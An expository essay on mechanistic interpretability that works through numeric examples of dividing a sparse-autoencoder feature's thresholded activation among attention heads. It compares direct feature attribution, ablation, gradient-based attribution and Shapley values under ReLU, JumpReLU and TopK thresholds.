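# Crediting attention heads for a feature's activation when a threshold intervenes

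## What is being divided when a feature's activation is credited to attention heads?

In the study of neural networks, attribution means dividing a number that a network has computed among the parts that produced it. Here the number is the activation of a *feature*, a direction inside a language model that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or text inside a question. The parts are *attention heads*, which carry information from one word of a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, use attribution to find out where in a model a feature comes from.

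Each attention head adds some amount to a sum, and these amounts are easy to list. But the feature's activation is zero whenever the sum falls short of a threshold. If two heads add 6 and 3, a third subtracts 9, and the feature stays at zero, it is not obvious what credit any of them should get.

### How the outputs of the heads add up

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side and move information between tokens.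 An MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately.

An attention head computes its output in three steps. First, it multiplies each token's residual stream by a matrix to get one *value vector* per token. It then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors, using attention weights that sum to 1. If the weights are 0.7 on one token and 0.3 on another, the sum is r = 0.7 v_1 + 0.3 v_2. Finally, it multiplies r by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

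An attention layer's output is a sum with one term per head, though the usual description makes this hard to see. That description stacks the results r_1, …, r_n of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the matrix can be cut into blocks, one per head, so the product equals W_1 r_1 + W_2 r_2 + … + W_n r_n. This equality is exact. Heads in the same layer also take no input from one another, so each term belongs to one head only.

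Attention weights depend non-linearly on the text, and most models rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they took on the text being studied. The sums are then exact, but they don't explain why a head gave a token the weight it did.

### Features and their thresholds

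A whole head is a poor unit of meaning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, an older and much-studied model, and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). Researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network that rewrites the model's vectors as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

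The two main kinds of such network are the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) and the *transcoder*. An SAE encodes a vector and reconstructs that same vector. A transcoder uses an MLP layer's input to reconstruct its output, so it can replace the layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes this distinction, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that the two differ only in their training objective. In both, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions, weighted by those activations.

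Attribution to heads concerns the encoder alone. For a single feature, it fits on one line:

activation = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the input vector and w is the feature's encoder weights. The dot product w · x multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. The constant b is the *bias*, σ is a threshold function, and the quantity inside the brackets is the *pre-activation*, z.

The threshold is there to keep the list of active features short. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and a description of a token that involved all of them would be unusable. The SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small often averaged fewer than 20 active features.

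The simplest threshold function is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that a feature's pre-activation may be high when the concept is present and low, but still above zero, when it is absent. If the two values are 4 and 1, the ReLU returns both unchanged, and the 1 is a false positive. Lowering the bias by 1 removes the false positive but also reduces the genuine activation to 3. The *JumpReLU* avoids this with a separate threshold θ, returning z when z exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. With θ at 2, the outputs are 4 and 0. The drawback is that the function is discontinuous, since its output jumps from 0 to θ as z crosses the threshold.

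Gao and colleagues use a different function, *TopK*, which has no fixed threshold. It keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to 0. Whether a pre-activation of 4 is kept therefore depends on the pre-activations of all the other features.

This problem is still current. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU SAEs, along with transcoders, for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. MLP neurons pose the same problem because they also pass weighted sums through a non-linear function, and they matter more than researchers used to think. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through neurons that were as sparse as circuits through SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features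 closely match single neurons.

### A sum small enough to check by hand

Kissane and colleagues train their SAEs on the results r_1, …, r_n of all the heads in a layer, laid end to end. The encoder weights then fall into matching slices, one per head, and the dot product w · x becomes a sum of n smaller dot products. The amount that head i adds is its *contribution*, c_i = w_i · r_i, a single number that can be positive or negative. So the pre-activation is

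z = b + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

and b collects whatever constants belong to no head. Some encoders, including the baseline that Gao and colleagues describe, subtract a fixed vector from the input before multiplying. That goes into b as well. For a transcoder, which takes its input from the residual stream, the same split works with W_i r_i in place of r_i, although the original token vector and the outputs of earlier layers then supply terms of their own.

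For example, a feature might receive contributions of 6 from head A, 3 from head B and −4 from head C, with a bias of −1. The pre-activation is then 6 + 3 − 4 − 1 = 4, and the ReLU returns 4.

If head C instead contributes −9 and everything else stays the same, the pre-activation is 6 + 3 − 9 − 1 = −1, and the ReLU returns 0. In this inactive variant, the feature does not fire, even though A and B contribute the same amounts as before.

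### Three things "which head caused this?" can mean

Someone who asks which head caused the activation may want to know what each head added to the sum. Reporting these contributions, which Kissane and colleagues call *direct feature attribution* (DFA), answers that question and requires only arithmetic.

Or the person may want to know what would change without the head. This requires an *ablation*, an experiment that replaces the head's output with a stand-in value and runs the computation again. For now, the stand-in is zero.

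Or the person may want to know what share of the output each head should get, with the shares accounting for the heads' entire combined effect. No experiment settles this directly. Researchers still want shares because they rank heads, put one number on each edge of a circuit diagram and prune the edges with small numbers.

Suppose there is no threshold and the output is simply z. Then it makes no difference which of these the person meant. Head A added 6. Removing A lowers the output from 4 to −2, a drop of 6. The bias alone would give −1, so the heads together raise the output by 5, which is 6 + 3 − 4. A makes a difference of 6 whichever other heads are present, so there is no reason to give it a larger or smaller share. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves more generally that several attribution methods that otherwise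 disagree, including multiplying each input by its gradient and removing inputs one at a time, return identical numbers on a linear model. For any group of inputs removed together, those numbers also sum to the change in output.

This easy case also arises in other fields. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) considers whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man does all the laying with mortar that the other prepared, comparing the amounts of brick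 and mortar would be a meaningless way to divide the credit.

With the ReLU back in place, the heads start to look less like two bricklayers.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active example: contribution | 6 | 3 | −4 | 5 |
| Active example: output lost without the head | 4 | 3 | −4 | 3 |
| Inactive variant: contribution | 6 | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| Inactive variant: output lost without the head | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

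A added 6, but removing it lowers the output by only 4, because the sum drops to −2 and the ReLU returns 0. Removing C raises the output from 4 to 8, so C's ablation effect is negative. With all three heads absent the ReLU returns 0, so the amount to be shared is 4. The contributions total 5 and the ablation effects total 3, so neither equals 4.

In the inactive variant, removing A or B alone changes nothing, so ablating either head doesn't reveal that it was pushing the feature up. The amount to be shared is 0. The contributions also total 0, but only by coincidence. If C had contributed −10, they would total −1 and the output would still be 0. A total of 0 also doesn't settle whether A and B should get positive shares that C cancels, or whether every head should get 0.

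A JumpReLU can make the ablation effect larger than the contribution. If θ is 3 in the active example, removing B lowers the sum to 1, which is below θ, so the output drops from 4 to 0. The ablation effect is then 4, although B contributed only 3.

A better way of dividing the credit cannot make one number per head match every ablation either. With the ordinary ReLU, removing A alone lowers the activation by 4 and removing B alone lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by 4, not the 7 that a simple sum would predict. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* makes the general point that once two inputs interact, a single number for each cannot match both the separate removals and the joint one.

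A ReLU interferes with dividing credit among heads only when some combination of them would take the sum below zero. If the bias were 10 instead of −1, no combination would, and the three answers would agree again. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact it becomes "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to them for an individual event, which is too strong for a ReLU. But features are sparse by design, so the sum is below zero on most tokens.

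Philosophers who try to measure degrees of causation face a similar split. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, compare measures of how necessary a cause was with measures of how close it came to being sufficient. In a forest fire, oxygen scores high on necessity, since nothing burns without it, and low on sufficiency, since forests always contain oxygen but rarely burn. A lightning strike can score low on necessity and high on sufficiency if a careless smoker might have started the fire anyway. In the example with three heads, there is a roughly similar difference between removing a head and adding it alone. With only the bias present, the output is 0. Adding A alone would raise it by 5, adding B alone would raise it by 2, and adding C alone would leave it at 0, whereas the ablation effects are 4, 3 and −4. Without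 the threshold, both sets of figures would be 6, 3 and −4.

Baron and colleagues would drop degrees of causation and name the measurable quantity instead. In one case they discuss, several people dump equal amounts of toxic liquid, but most of one person's share evaporates. Each person can be blamed according to how much pollution they caused. This is good advice for contributions and ablation effects, which are both definite facts about the network, but it does not determine each head's share of the activation. Each litre in a lake came from a particular person, whereas an activation of 4 after a ReLU is not made up of units that belong to A, B or C. Someone has to choose a rule for dividing it and justify the choice.

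## What does the direct linear decomposition measure, and what does the threshold hide from it?

The simplest rule for dividing a feature's activation among heads is to ignore the threshold and list what each head added to the sum. In the running example, this gives 6 to head A, 3 to head B, −4 to head C and −1 to the bias. The rule takes only one dot product per head and no extra run of the model. The figures are exact, but they divide the pre-activation rather than the activation itself, which makes a large difference on some tokens and none on others.

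### Contributions by head and by source token

Kissane and colleagues define two versions of direct feature attribution (DFA). One of them, DFA by head, is the list of contributions c_i = w_i · r_i. The name comes from direct logit attribution, an older technique that decomposes a model's next-token scores in the same way. The paper's formula leaves out the SAE's bias terms for brevity, so the heads' contributions sum to z − b, not to z.

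The second version, DFA by source position, goes one step further back. A head's result is a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token the head can attend to:

r_i = a_i1 v_i1 + a_i2 v_i2 + …

Here a_is is the attention weight that head i gives to token s. Taking the dot product with w_i on both sides gives

c_i = a_i1 (w_i · v_i1) + a_i2 (w_i · v_i2) + …

Each term now belongs to one head and one source token. Suppose the text has two tokens, and head A gives them attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the dot products are 9 and −1, the first token supplies 6.3 and the second −0.3, which add up to A's contribution of 6. With made-up figures for the other two heads, the whole split looks like this:

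| | First token | Second token | DFA by head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 6.3 | −0.3 | 6 |
| Head B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Head C | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| DFA by source position | 7.3 | −2.3 | 5 |

The row totals are DFA by head and the column totals are DFA by source position. Both are exact as long as the attention weights stay frozen.

A source position may hold information about words elsewhere in the text, because earlier layers may already have moved it there. Kissane and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 Small with the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". For one layer 10 feature, active on the last token, the position of "is" contributed the most, at 0.52. "Friend" contributed 0.31 and "Dave" only 0.11, while the marker at the start of the text subtracted 0.27. When the researchers applied the decomposition again to earlier layers, they found that the position of "is" carried information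 about Dave, so someone who saw only the first set of numbers would have underestimated how much the name mattered.

The same dot product works for single neurons. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied MLP neurons that promote one particular next token, such as "as" or "only". They scored each head by the dot product of its output and the neuron's input weights, or zero if the head is in a later layer than the neuron. For the neuron that promotes "as", they found a head in GPT-2 that scored highly in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as".

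In their method, a head counts as active when its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. This picks out heads that push a neuron up strongly and leaves out heads that push it down. The neurons in these models also use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that returns about 0.84 for a pre-activation of 1. So even when a neuron is active, the contributions only approximately add up to its output.

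### A second score, taken from the decoder

DFA needs a text to run on. Kissane and colleagues also propose a score that needs only the SAE's weights, which they call *weight-based head attribution*. It uses the decoder instead of the encoder. A feature's decoder direction d falls into one slice per head, just as the encoder weights do. The score for head i is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

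h_i = ‖d_i‖ / (‖d_1‖ + ‖d_2‖ + … + ‖d_n‖)

If three heads' slices have lengths 5, 3 and 2, the heads score 50%, 30% and 20%. The researchers treat each score as a proxy for how strongly that head writes the feature.

The decoder score and DFA can differ a good deal. The decoder score is a length, so it is never negative and can't distinguish a head that supports a feature from one that opposes it. It is also the same for every text, while DFA changes from token to token. The decoder describes the heads' outputs when the feature is active, but the encoder determines whether it is active. A head that only suppresses a feature could therefore have a long encoder slice but a very short decoder slice, and so a decoder score close to zero.

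The decoder score is still useful for searching through thousands of features. Kissane and colleagues used it to choose ten features to inspect for each head of GPT-2 Small, and from these they estimated how many heads have several roles. They also tested it on GELU-2L, a small two-layer model. Head 1.6 of that model (layer 1, head 6, counting from zero) is an *induction head*. When a token appears for a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and promotes that token as the next one.

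The researchers collected all 586 features for which head 1.6 had a decoder score of at least 60%. They then checked on real text whether each feature stayed off the first time a pair of tokens appeared and fired when the first token of the pair came up again. Of these features, 450 passed, compared with only 3 of 500 control features for which head 1.6 scored below 10%. So the decoder score does help predict this behaviour, at least when a single head dominates. The researchers call the score an imperfect proxy, and note that selecting features which rely mostly on one head misses behaviour that several heads produce together.

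### One head or several

The most detailed DFA results also come from GELU-2L. One of its features fires when the model should predict "board" by induction. For example, if a text contains "blackboard" and later the token "black", the feature fires on the second "black". Kissane and colleagues computed DFA for this feature over 10 million tokens, and head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the squared contributions. When they split the total by source position, most of it came from earlier "board" tokens, and that share rose above 99.9% for activations above 5. This fits the usual account of an induction head, which finds the earlier "board" and copies it forward.

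Another feature fires inside questions that begin with "Which" and promotes a question mark. Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the squared contributions. When contributions were broken down by source position, "Which" tokens supplied over half of the total, and over 95% for activations above 2. All three heads mainly moved information from "Which", but they did not always attend to the same positions. In one text with two instances of the word, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both.

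The researchers could not tell whether the three heads were jointly performing one function or performing slightly different functions whose results the SAE had merged. DFA can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures how much each head contributed, not why the head attended where it did. The "Which" feature is not the only one that draws on several heads. When the researchers measured the top head's share for each feature in the layer, they found that some features depended almost entirely on one head, while others drew on many of the layer's eight.

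The researchers call the percentages the "fraction of variance explained", but they calculated each one by dividing the sum of a head's squared contributions by the sum of squares for all heads. In the running example the squares are 36, 9 and 16, so the shares would be 59% for A, 15% for B and 26% for C. Squaring removes the sign, so C gets a larger share than B even though C pushes the feature down.

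Squaring also exaggerates the largest head's share. If one head contributes 10.5 and seven others contribute 1 each, the first accounts for 94% of the sum of squares but only 60% of the plain sum. The result for "board" is therefore good evidence that one head dominates, but it does not mean that the head supplied 94% of the activation.

### The objection about the ReLU

The researchers first described DFA in an online post. A commenter pointed out that a feature's activation is the output of a ReLU, which is non-linear, so it was unclear whether one could find each head's contribution to it. The researchers replied that they always use the pre-activation, which is a linear function of the heads' results and equals the output whenever the feature is active, and they edited the post to clarify this.

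The reply is correct about the value. On an active token, contributions that add up to the pre-activation, including the bias, also add up to the output. But the pre-activation and the output are no longer equal when head A is removed. The reply therefore justifies using DFA to break down the number 4, but not reading A's 6 as the amount of activation that depends on A.

How far apart these two readings are follows from a short calculation. Removing head i from an active feature leaves a sum of z − c_i. If this is still positive, the output falls by exactly c_i. If it is zero or negative, the ReLU returns 0 and the output falls by the whole of z. So for an active feature with a ReLU,

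output lost without head i = the smaller of c_i and z

DFA and one-at-a-time removal therefore agree about every head whose contribution is no larger than the activation, including every head with a negative contribution. In the example they disagree only about A, whose contribution of 6 exceeds the activation of 4, so their totals differ too. DFA's total for the heads is 1 more than the activation, and the bias accounts for the difference. The removal effects add up to 1 less than the activation, and no term in the sum corresponds to the missing 1.

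DFA is most misleading when the feature activates weakly. If head C contributed −7.5 instead of −4, the pre-activation would be 6 + 3 − 7.5 − 1 = 0.5. DFA would still credit A with 6 and B with 3, making A look twice as important. But removing either one would lower the activation from 0.5 to 0. A researcher who kept A and removed B because of its smaller DFA would stop the feature from firing.

Strong activations are safer only if the contributions don't grow along with them. If one head adds 25 and the bias is −5, the activation is 20, and removing the head lowers it by only 20. The drop equals the head's full contribution only if the other terms, including the bias, keep the sum above zero on their own. For a feature like "board", which depends almost entirely on one head, they may well not. Removing the head then switches the feature off, and any part of its contribution beyond the amount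 needed to bring the sum to zero makes no difference to the output.

The same reply applies to a JumpReLU, since its output also equals the pre-activation on active tokens, but it is weaker. Removing a head lowers the activation by c_i only if the remaining sum stays above the threshold θ. Otherwise, the activation drops to zero. With θ at 3, removing either A or B lowers the activation from 4 to zero, so DFA overstates the effect of removing one and understates the effect of removing the other.

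Under TopK, which keeps only the k largest pre-activations, a head can switch a feature off by raising a rival's pre-activation. Suppose k is 1, the example feature has a pre-activation of 4, and its only close rival has 3.5, so the example feature is active. If a fourth head added 1 to the rival and nothing to the example feature, the rival would rise to 4.5 and the example feature would switch off. DFA would give this head zero, because it contributed nothing to the example feature's own sum.

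Losing this competition is also a practical problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a decoder direction in the right place while the matching encoder entry almost never makes it into the top k. A researcher would miss this in a list of head contributions unless they also looked at the pre-activations of the competing features.

### The disagreement about head 5

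The reader who raised the ReLU also suggested that it might explain a discrepancy in a footnote to the post. For the "Which" feature, head 5 appeared important according to DFA but not according to the decoder weights. The researchers called this a "weird anomaly" that they did not fully understand.

The threshold can't be the direct cause, because neither calculation applies it. The researchers computed DFA from pre-activations, using tokens where the feature was active and the ReLU therefore changed nothing. They computed the decoder score from weights alone.

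A more likely explanation is that the two scores use different weights. The encoder and decoder weights of the same feature often point in different directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was lower for features that closely resembled other features. The paper attributes this to the encoder having to detect its own feature without responding to similar ones, so it points away from their directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also calls the mismatch "natural and necessary", and attributes the encoder's direction mainly to the need to keep features sparse.

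A small example shows how this could produce a case like head 5. Suppose a layer has two heads that each output a single number. Feature P has the decoder direction (1, 0), so the first head gets a decoder score of 100% and the second gets 0%. A similar feature, Q, has the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6).

In this example, which has no threshold, the encoder (1, −4/3) detects P and ignores Q, because its dot product is 1 with P and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 with Q. When both features are present at strength 1, the heads output 1.8 and 0.6. The first head contributes 1.8 to P and the second contributes −0.8, which add up to the correct answer of 1. The second head's contribution corrects for the presence of Q. It accounts for 16% of the squared contributions, although the head's decoder score is zero.

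Another possibility is that a head outputs nearly the same vector on every token. If this always adds 5 to a feature's pre-activation and the bias subtracts 5, the head does not help separate questions that begin with "Which" from other text. It would still account for a large share of the squared contributions, because the calculation does not first subtract each head's average. The decoder has a separate bias vector that can reproduce the constant output, so the feature's decoder slice for this head need not be long.

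The reader's suggestion may still be indirectly right. An SAE with a ReLU learns encoder weights that keep the pre-activation below zero on the wrong tokens, which is one reason the encoder can differ from the decoder. The anomaly would then result from how the SAE learned its weights, not from an error in applying a linear method to a non-linear function. Comparing the lengths of head 5's encoder and decoder slices, and recomputing DFA after subtracting each head's average contribution, would help distinguish these explanations.

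### Tokens on which the feature stays off

The reply to the reader covers only active features. In the inactive variant, where head C contributes −9, the three contributions and the bias add up to −1 but the output is 0, so DFA no longer divides the output. The −1 is how far the feature is below its threshold.

The individual contributions still show that heads A and B together pushed the feature up by 9 and that C cancelled all of it, which we could not learn from the effects of removing A or B alone.

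A common alternative gives up this information. *Gradient times contribution* multiplies each head's contribution by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the contribution changes slightly. For a ReLU the gradient is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative. The method therefore returns the same numbers as DFA on active tokens and zero for every head on inactive ones:

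| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total for heads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active example: DFA | 6 | 3 | −4 | 5 | 4 |
| Active example: gradient times contribution | 6 | 3 | −4 | 5 | 4 |
| Inactive variant: DFA | 6 | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive variant: gradient times contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros add up to the correct output, but removing head C would raise that output from 0 to 8. The gradient does not capture this effect because it describes only very small changes, and the output stays at 0 until C's contribution rises from −9 to above −8.

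Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem in their attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a given text. They take the gradient of the target feature's pre-activation rather than of its output, so an influence on an inactive feature does not automatically vanish. But inactive features are usually not in the diagram.

Researchers concentrate on the tokens where a feature fires because those tokens are the best guide to what it represents, and because nearly all features are off on any one token. The SAE that Kissane and colleagues trained on GELU-2L has about 16,000 features, of which 12 are active on an average token. They added up squared contributions over the tokens where a feature was active. Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 texts through the model and kept only the 20 that activated each neuron most. They list this as a limitation, since a neuron's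 highest activations are only part of its behaviour.

But choosing tokens this way also changes which heads appear to matter. Suppose heads A and B always contribute 6 and 3, the bias is always −1, and head C contributes −9 on half of the tokens and 0 on the other half. Head C alone then determines when the feature is active. The pre-activation is 8 when C contributes 0, so the feature fires, and −1 when C contributes −9, so the feature stays off.

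On the active tokens, however, C's contribution is always 0. Measured on those tokens alone, A accounts for 80% of the squared contributions, B for 20% and C for none. Over all the tokens, C has the largest share, at 47%. The first calculation is correct, but it leaves out every token on which C contributed.

Real heads rarely behave this simply, but the bias is in the same direction. A feature fires when its sum is high, which tends to happen when the positive contributions are large and the negative ones are small. Active tokens therefore tend to make the heads that support a feature look stronger than they are, and the heads that suppress it look weaker. Computing DFA on tokens where the feature almost fired would correct some of this bias and requires no new mathematics.

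Suppression of this kind matters in large models. Ameisen and colleagues applied their method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features that represent being unable to answer a question. Features for familiar names, or for questions with known answers, suppress them. To understand why the model makes up an answer about someone it knows nothing about, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Attribution graphs omit these features by default because the graphs contain only active features.

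*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2025) provides independent evidence for part of this mechanism. It identifies SAE features that detect whether a model recognises a name as one it can recall facts about. Intervening on these features could change whether the model refused to answer. Here a suppressed feature helps explain a wrong answer that users see.

Anthropic's researchers found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one mentioning a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, and the other an invented one, such as "Michael Batkin". They looked at every feature that was active on at least one of the two prompts. The "can't answer" features were active for the invented name, so they became candidates for what the model was suppressing for the well-known one. This comparison works well when a researcher already suspects which contrast matters. It doesn't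 help much with exploring a graph without a hypothesis, which is one of the main attractions of attribution graphs.

The difficulty remains when we look at a model's weights instead of a single prompt. Many connections between features are interference with no real role. Ameisen and colleagues warn that filtering these out by keeping only pairs of features that fire together would discard important inhibitory connections. If one feature consistently prevents another from firing, the two will rarely or never be active at the same time.

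More recent work has kept the restriction to active features. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), built for a model that handles both images and text, include only active transcoder features, along with the input tokens and outputs. Suppression can still appear in such graphs as negative edges. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that some features in an image-generating model suppress a competing concept through negative edges. Replacing one concept with another in the picture required changing both the features that were present and those suppressing the alternative.

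Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for suppressed features, without knowing in advance what to look for, by listing the inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. This would work in the inactive variant, where removing head C raises the output to 8. It would fail if a second head also contributed −9. The pre-activation would then be −10, and removing either suppressor would leave it at −1, so the feature would stay off. Removing both would raise the output to 8.

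## How does the Shapley value divide a thresholded sum?

Removing a single head measures its effect only when all the others are present, so when two heads suppress a feature, removing either one can leave the feature off. A head's *Shapley value* is its average effect when added to every possible set of other heads, including the empty set. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

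### Heads as players

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a number v(S) for every group S of them, which is what that group could earn by itself. Here the players are the heads, and v(S) is the feature's activation when only the heads in S contribute:

v(S) = σ(b + the sum of c_i over the heads i in S)

The bias is not a player, so it is present in every set. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley*, turn a network into a game by replacing absent inputs with a baseline value. In this game the baseline is zero, so an absent head simply drops out of the sum. The running example has eight possible sets of heads:

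| Heads present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with the bias | −1 | 5 | 2 | −5 | 8 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| v(S), after the ReLU | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Now imagine that the heads join one at a time. Head A raises the activation by 5 if it joins first, because the bias uses up 1 of its 6. If B is already there, B has covered the bias and A raises the activation by the full 6. If only C is there, A raises it by just 1. The Shapley value of a head is the average change it makes on joining, over every order in which the heads could join. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, write this as

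φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where π runs over all n! orders and P is the set of heads that come before head i. Three heads have six orders:

| Order of joining | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 3 | −4 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 3 | −4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
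| Average | 25/6 ≈ 4.17 | 13/6 ≈ 2.17 | −14/6 ≈ −2.33 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 4 because its changes take the activation from 0 with no heads to 4 with all three. The averages, which are the Shapley values, therefore also add up to 4, unlike the contributions and the ablation effects. If the bias were 10, the activation would be 10 before any head joined, and the Shapley values would add up to the activation with all three heads minus 10.

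Heads in the same layer run at the same time, so these orders do not describe anything that happens in the model. They are a way of weighting the sets, and Ancona and colleagues give an equivalent formula without them:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over the sets of heads that do not contain head i, and |S| is the number of heads in S. With three heads, the weight is 1/3 when no other head is present, 1/6 for each set with one other head, and 1/3 when both are present. Head A gets 5/3 + 6/6 + 1/6 + 4/3 = 25/6. The first term comes from adding A alone, and the last comes from ablating A when both other heads are present. The Shapley value gives these two measurements equal weight and also includes the two cases where one other head is present.

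The weights come from forming groups by adding heads in a random order. Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, point out that a random order makes every group size equally likely, whereas switching inputs on and off independently makes medium-sized groups more likely. If we tossed a fair coin to include or exclude each of the other heads instead, A, B and C would get 4, 2 and −2.5. These values are given by the Banzhaf index, a close relative of the Shapley value. They total 3.5, which leaves half a unit of the activation unexplained.

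### Dividing an activation of zero

In the inactive variant, head C contributes −9 and the feature stays off. Any set that includes C has a value of 0, and the sets without C keep their old values.

| Order of joining | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 3 | −8 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | −8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
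| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16/6 ≈ 2.67 | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 | −23/6 ≈ −3.83 | 0 |

The Shapley value assigns C negative credit for the activation it prevented, and assigns A and B positive credit for the activation they would have produced without C. C's negative credit is smaller in magnitude than the 8 units that removing it would restore, because C sometimes joins when there is little or nothing to suppress.

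Li and Cui work through a similar table for a silent ReLU neuron. Its three inputs contribute −1, 4 and −3, and its bias is −1, so its pre-activation is −1. Averaging over the six orders in which the inputs can be added gives Shapley values of −1/6, 8/6 and −7/6. A silent neuron has zero gradient, so during training it doesn't learn from that example. Li and Cui proposed training with a gradient derived from approximate Shapley values, which can be nonzero even when the neuron is silent.

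The Shapley value also changes gradually as a feature switches off. If C contributes −7.5, the activation is 0.5 and the three heads get 17/6, 8/6 and −22/6, close to their values in the inactive variant. Gradient times contribution gives 6, 3 and −7.5 while the feature is barely active, then drops to zero for every head as soon as the feature turns off.

But the Shapley value loses some information about inactive features. Once C contributes −8 or less, every set that includes it has a value of 0, so the Shapley values are the same whether C contributes −9 or −100. The Shapley values are also zero for every head if no combination of heads can reach the threshold, however large the individual contributions are. A researcher who wants to know how far a feature is from firing still needs the pre-activation.

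The method helps most when there are two suppressors. If a fourth head, D, also contributes −9, ablating C or D alone has no effect, but the Shapley values are 1.75 for A, 0.75 for B, and −1.25 each for C and D. Both suppressors get negative values because the calculation includes orders in which one joins before the other, when A or B has already activated the feature. A researcher doesn't have to guess which pair of heads to remove.

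### What changes with a JumpReLU

The same definition works for a JumpReLU, even though its output is discontinuous. With θ at 1.5, only the set {A, C} has a different value in the active example than it has under a ReLU. Heads A and C together bring the sum to 1, which a ReLU returns unchanged but this JumpReLU sets to 0.

| Order of joining | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C | Total |
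|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 3 | −4 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 4 |

Head B gains credit because A cannot keep the feature on by itself once C is present. When B joins last, it raises the sum above the threshold and gets credit for the whole jump in activation from 0 to 4. With a ReLU, adding a head never changes the activation by more than the size of that head's contribution.

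### Which rankings can change

In all of these examples, A gets the most credit, B the next most and C the least, the same order as their contributions. More generally, for any threshold function that never decreases, a head with a larger signed contribution never gets a smaller Shapley value.

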